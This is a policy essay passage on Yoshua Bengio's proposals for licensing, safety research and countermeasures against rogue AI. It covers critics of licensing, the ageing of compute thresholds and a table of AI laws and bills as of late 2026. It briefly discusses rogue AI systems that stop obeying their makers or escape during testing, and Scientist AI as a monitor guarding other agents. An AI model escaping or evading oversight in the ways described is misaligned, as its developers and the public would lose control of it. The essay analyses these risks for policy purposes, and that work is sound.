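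Bengio has since qualified his demand for openness. In the 2024 security paper, he distinguishes research that everyone can safely share, such as general methods for evaluating risks, from research that would also make AI more capable. For example, predicting harm well requires a good understanding of how the world works, which an AI could also use to plan harm. Sharing this second kind of research globally could worsen every danger on his list. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a laboratory may not know which kind of research it has done until somebody builds on it.

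Bengio's largest contribution to public research of this kind is the International AI Safety Report. In 2024, as the work was starting, he was chairing a panel of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, with more than 70 experts. The reports summarise the evidence and the disagreements, and leave policy to governments. They are therefore useful to people who reject Bengio's proposals, but it would be wrong to cite them as an endorsement of licensing.

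Bengio has held to his request for research more than to any other part of his programme. Hersey reports that in November 2025 he called state investment in it the "most important project for the future of humanity". The following September he told the Security Council that the world needed "true scientific independence from the companies". Anthropic's limits on what METR could publish show why he might want that independence. He said the world also needed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

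### Countermeasures against people who break the rules

When Bengio told the senators that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, he added that some people would ignore the rules. A little arithmetic shows how optimistic that makes the figure. Let *s* be the share of the risk that comes from people whom the rules don't affect, and suppose that regulation divides the rest of the risk by *k*. The total risk then falls by a factor of

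1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*].

If *s* is 5%, eliminating everyone else's risk through regulation still leaves that 5%, so the total falls only twentyfold. If regulation cuts everyone else's risk by a factor of a hundred, the total falls about seventeenfold. For a hundredfold reduction overall, rule-breakers can account for at most 1% of the original risk, and at 1%, regulation must eliminate everyone else's risk completely.

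Nobody has measured *s*, and it probably changes over time. In 2023, as Bengio told the hearing, very few companies could train the largest models. The share grows as training becomes cheaper, or as developers publish the parameters of more powerful models. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio credits open-weight models with speeding up research, including his own group's, and with spreading power more widely. But he warns that a bad actor can delete the lines of code that contain a model's safety conditions, or retrain the model to remove its caution. A rule against publishing dangerous models would therefore also reduce *s*, even among people who would not obey the rule, because they could not download those models.

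Bengio's third request is for research on countermeasures, because some risk would remain even under perfect regulation. In the 5% example, perfect regulation would reduce the danger twentyfold. If defences then stopped four out of five of the remaining rogue AIs, the reduction would be hundredfold. These defences wouldn't make rogue AIs rarer, which is what Bengio's estimate was about, but they would make a catastrophe less likely.

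He wanted a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries to do this work, funded mostly by governments. The laboratories would be non-profit and independent, so that commercial and national interests would not distract them from defending humanity. They would share classified results with one another, pool their expensive computers and work closely with national security agencies. At the hearing, Bengio suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He wanted safety rules to include China, but countermeasures to be limited to allies.

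Bengio preferred a network to a single centre for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to build these defences, so it makes sense to try different approaches. The second is that a democracy might turn authoritarian. If it were the only country with a superhuman AI, no other country could resist it, whereas a network would still have its other members to do so.

The defences may themselves be powerful AI. The essay's abstract describes classified research to design aligned systems that can protect people from dangerous ones. But Bengio also argues that nobody yet knows how to align such systems, so the third request can't fully succeed unless the second does. He warned the senators to take care not to "create the problem that we're trying to solve". Russell suggested at the hearing that computers could instead run only programs that come with proof of their safety, which might stop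 a rogue AI from spreading without needing a friendly AI to fight it.

By 2024 Bengio was considering a larger role for laboratories of this type. In his security paper, he suggests that a network of non-profit laboratories under multilateral control could develop human-level and superhuman AI. One of his models is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. He also considers partnerships in which companies do most frontier work under government security and sell safe products based on it. He thinks nationalisation is unlikely. These ideas go well beyond the proposals in his testimony, which would have left frontier development to licensed companies and other organisations.

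No government has built such a network. In 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit organisation that tries to make AI safe by design. Its main project, "Scientist AI", is meant to be non-agentic, with no goals of its own and no ability to take actions. It would learn to explain what it observes and to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. One proposed use is to guard other systems. If Heron were about to mix two chemicals, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that this would hurt someone, and separate software would block the experiment if the chance was too high.

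Scientist AI is a more practical version of the harmless "oracle" that Bengio imagined in 2023, and a simple program could likewise turn it into an agent. Used as a guard, it also protects only the systems that include it, and a developer in a hurry may leave it out. Regulators could usefully require it, but they would still need that requirement and the limits on access.

Bengio has also begun to appeal to people other than politicians. Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that he recently wrote an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Scott connects the letter with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models and allow more time for regulation and safer designs. The letter could work, since companies can't easily replace their best researchers. But the employees who worry most about safety are the most likely to leave,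 and their employers might then become less careful.

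## The case against licensing, and what governments have done

Most published critics of AI licensing were responding to advocates other than Bengio. Ten weeks before he testified, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the same Senate subcommittee for an agency to license powerful AI, and Microsoft's president soon called for much the same. Many critics suspected those companies of wanting licensing to keep competitors out. That suspicion hardly applies to Bengio, a university professor, but other objections apply to any licensing scheme, including his.

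### Rules that miss their target

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assess American proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They consider whether the technology needed to comply with each proposal exists and whether any public body could enforce it. They also warn that even a workable rule may not reduce the harm that prompted it.

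Their main example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. If chatbots add so little, licensing them would reduce the risk only slightly, and controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers would do more. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no significant help, supports this argument for mid-2025 models. But someone has to repeat the comparison for every new generation of models, which requires the government to know which models exist and to have access to them.

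The essay's doubts about licensing are harder to answer. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, whereas a pilot can be tested on landing a plane. The essay argues that no federal agency had the resources to do audits, and that private auditors are hard to keep independent. It recommends collecting reports of AI accidents and supervising private auditors, but advises against a new super-agency. Bengio also wants accident reporting and supervised auditors, so the main disagreement is about the agency and the licences.

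The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gives the best defence of registration. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments need information about frontier AI to regulate it, and that private companies hold most of that information. Under a plan she first proposed in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, developers would confidentially tell the government a model's size, its training data, their test results and any risks they know of, but would not have to meet any standard. Cuéllar also co-wrote the Stanford essay, so the two camps overlap.

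Hadfield's scheme also includes a means of enforcement. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered, and the government could halt sales by suspending the registration. Registration would therefore work like a licence that every developer gets automatically and can later lose. Whether it is harmless depends partly on who has the power to suspend it.

### A threshold that ages

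Most registration schemes rely on a compute threshold. Suppose Heron, the imaginary drug-design model, took 10^26 operations to train, and the law covers models from that figure upwards. Suppose also that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold every year. After *t* years, a rival can match Heron with

10^26 / 3^*t*

operations. That is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The rival's model is just as capable, but its maker has nothing to report.

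Threefold is a plausible rate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. But their range ran from five to fourteen months. After three years, matching Heron would take 1.7 × 10^25 operations at the slow end and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast end. With that much uncertainty, legislators can't sensibly fix a schedule of falling thresholds in advance. A regulator would have to keep adjusting the threshold, and each reduction would also cover older, less capable models that threaten nobody.

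Bengio's answer at the Montreal panel in 2023 partly avoids this. According to Obvia, IVADO and Mila, he wanted to register very large language models that could program above a certain level, and to keep them off the internet. A model's ability is closer to what matters than the amount of computation, but a developer can measure ability only once there is a model to test, whereas it can estimate the computation beforehand. It would make sense to choose which models to examine by their computation, then decide what to require of their developers based on what the models can do. Hadfield defends a compute threshold on similar grounds. She would set it just beyond the largest existing model because the government has no knowledge of models past that point, whether or not danger begins there.

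A fixed threshold still catches the first company to reach a new ability, so it gives some warning. The value of that warning depends on how quickly others catch up.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think others catch up very quickly. They have opposed licensing since June 2023, when they called it "neither feasible nor effective". In April 2025 they set out a wider view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Institute, which was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson rather than to Bengio.

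Kapoor and Narayanan write that nuclear controls were enormously costly but more or less enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid online access to capable models, and perhaps research as well. If all this delays those people by only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

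Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. After early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, engineers patched software faster and companies paid people to report flaws, but governments didn't restrict computers. For years, automated tools have been better than humans at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download these tools, but they are now used mainly for defense because defenders know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of DNA orders. They admit that the early years were rough, when teenagers could bring down major websites.

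Opponents of licensing also fear that governments will keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking. A licensing law could meet similar resistance in court. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the US Constitution significantly constrains model licensing, and that the First Amendment's free speech protections may cover models' algorithms or outputs to some degree.

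This is the strongest case against relying on licences, but it is about misuse. Better-defended hospitals would limit what a rogue AI could do, but they would not help anyone notice that a company's own system had stopped obeying its makers. A few months can matter too, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani were calling for a "broad portfolio" of defences, with alignment as one part and resilience as the most neglected.

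Bengio's testimony also calls for some resilience measures, including controls on biotechnology companies and research on countermeasures. The dispute is over what to fund first. Advocates of resilience concede that it requires many agencies, legislatures and local bodies to work together, which the US government does not do well.

### Who would hold the licences

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. His Brookings essay *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) draws on that experience to respond to Altman and Microsoft. Broadcasters originally had to serve the public in return for their licences, but over the years they used the wealth from those licences to weaken or remove those duties. Wheeler expects AI companies to do the same.

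Wheeler also describes shutting down a pirate radio station made up of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Open-weight models would make pirate AI as easy to set up as pirate radio. He prefers standards that apply to everyone and are based on a product's effects, much as his commission required a talking Elmo doll not to interfere with radio signals. He still wants a new federal agency to enforce those standards, so licensing is the only one of Altman's three requests that he rejects.

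Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, makes a more radical argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published about two weeks before Bengio testified. If AI becomes as powerful as its critics fear, he reasons, whoever has full access to it will have enormous power over everyone else. Licensing would hand that power to a few companies and governments, and it would attract the people who most want to dominate others. Howard would regulate how people use AI and leave its development open, so that many people can study the models and build defences.

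Bengio shares the fear of concentrated power and tries to address it by requiring some licence holders to serve the public. Howard's argument is stronger than that safeguard, which depends on the same governments that might abuse the technology. But Howard's critics are right that openness is risky, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Whether wide access is safe probably depends on how fast defenders can act. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and an attacker with a new virus could do harm in the meantime.

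### Licences and lawsuits

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Verge that licensing could become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies announce that they are licensed, carry on as before and face no real liability when something goes wrong. She was criticising licensing proposals in general, and said that industry figures use talk of future superhuman systems to postpone accountability.

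In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a demanding alternative, strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so Weil suggests charging developers for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it, which would give them a reason to prevent the catastrophe. If a system did $10 million of damage, and experts testified that the same behaviour had one chance in ten thousand of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a court might add something like $100 million in punitive damages.

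But courts would have to estimate such odds, and there might be no smaller warning before a dangerous system causes serious harm. Liability can therefore supplement prior approval but not replace it. Legislators can also write into the law that a licence does not protect its holder from lawsuits. If they do, West's objection supports careful drafting much more than it supports having no licences.

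### Uses, models and companies

Sonja Solomun, then deputy director of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, spoke on the Montreal panel with Bengio, so her view is closer to a direct reply. She suggested starting from the EU's approach, which regulates particular uses of AI rather than the technology "as such". A regulator could then ban a use outright, such as making people accept surveillance to get housing or education. Like Bengio, she wanted independent audits and an independent regulator.

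Rules on how AI is used suit a housing algorithm better than a frontier model, because thieves could copy a frontier model from a laboratory, or it could escape during testing, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Hadfield compares general-purpose AI with electricity, which governments regulate directly in addition to regulating appliances.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a third target, the company itself, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would choose which companies to cover by features such as spending on AI research. The rules could then apply to a developer's security and internal use of models as well as its products. This avoids much of the trouble with compute thresholds, since a large developer stays covered even when its models need less computation, but it would miss a small company that caught up without spending much.

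### Rival states

Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke and another of the Montreal speakers, thinks states are unlikely to restrain themselves. According to Obvia, IVADO and Mila, he said that efforts to stop the spread of cyberweapons were hardly working. When one state gains an advantage, others copy it, and the strongest want to limit everyone else's arsenals while building their own. Yet he recommended the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a model for AI.

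These positions are compatible. The nuclear treaty also let the strongest states keep their weapons, and many other countries joined because they gained access to peaceful technology and some assurance that their neighbours weren't building nuclear weapons. Inspections provided that assurance, and AI still lacks them. Caroline Lequesne doubted that a global agreement would come soon and put more hope in Europe, because companies that want to sell in a large market often follow its rules elsewhere too.

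Representative Whitesides's office reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. A treaty could help competitors who would each like to slow down if the others did. But the signatories asked only for tools, and nobody yet knows whether China would agree to use them.

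### Laws and bills

Legislators have been much readier to demand information than to require permission.

| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Tools it uses |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Registration above 10^26 operations, with results of developers' own safety tests |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | Lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended | Audits where the minister suspected a breach; penalties |
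| California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Yearly outside audits; lawsuits by the state |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety reports to the public and the state; fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | Safety and incident reports; fines |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Registration above 10^25 operations; developers' own tests; fines |
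| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the US Senate in December 2026 | Licences for models; independent testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | Government testing; power to block release; liability |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal in the US House | Independent testing; power to block dangerous models |

Bengio had offered AIDA, a Canadian bill, as a model. It was one of two measures he welcomed in 2023 that disappeared in the same month.

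SB 1047 was the closest any American legislature came to Bengio's programme. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In an August 2024 letter, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig defended it as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed that it was mild because it required no licence and imposed no strict liability. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is the same problem of ageing thresholds, and it is a reason to revise the threshold, not to exempt the largest models.

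California's SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the audits. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from his office, the largest companies must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and whistleblowers get protection. New York's law is similar, and neither state makes developers wait for approval.

Europe has gone further, and its notification duty is the rule in force that comes closest to the registration Bengio asked for. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty to report incidents has "key limitations" and that serious cases could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act with its purpose in mind.

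The US government has mostly relied on promises. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a September 2026 pact in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted independent audits and stronger internal controls. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies made a nonbinding agreement with the administration's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds January dates for control standards and board reviews. These audits could produce useful information, but they are open to West's objection because the companies choose the auditors and no law obliges them to act on the findings.

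Congress has moved slowly. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor when Saxena wrote that September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The same month, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing, were still pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A separate bill, the AI LEAD Act by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and make developers and deployers liable for harm (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

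The newest proposals are much closer to Bengio's. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is licensing in the full sense. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Its original version, from July, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That threshold is far below the catastrophes Bengio fears most.

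The SAFE AI Act would do the most. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow, which Bengio did not ask for in 2023. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but a House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

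The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about fivefold in that time. However, a regulator needs time to hire people who can judge a frontier model. LawAI argues that building this capacity takes years, so governments have to begin before the dangerous abilities arrive. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any proposal it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.
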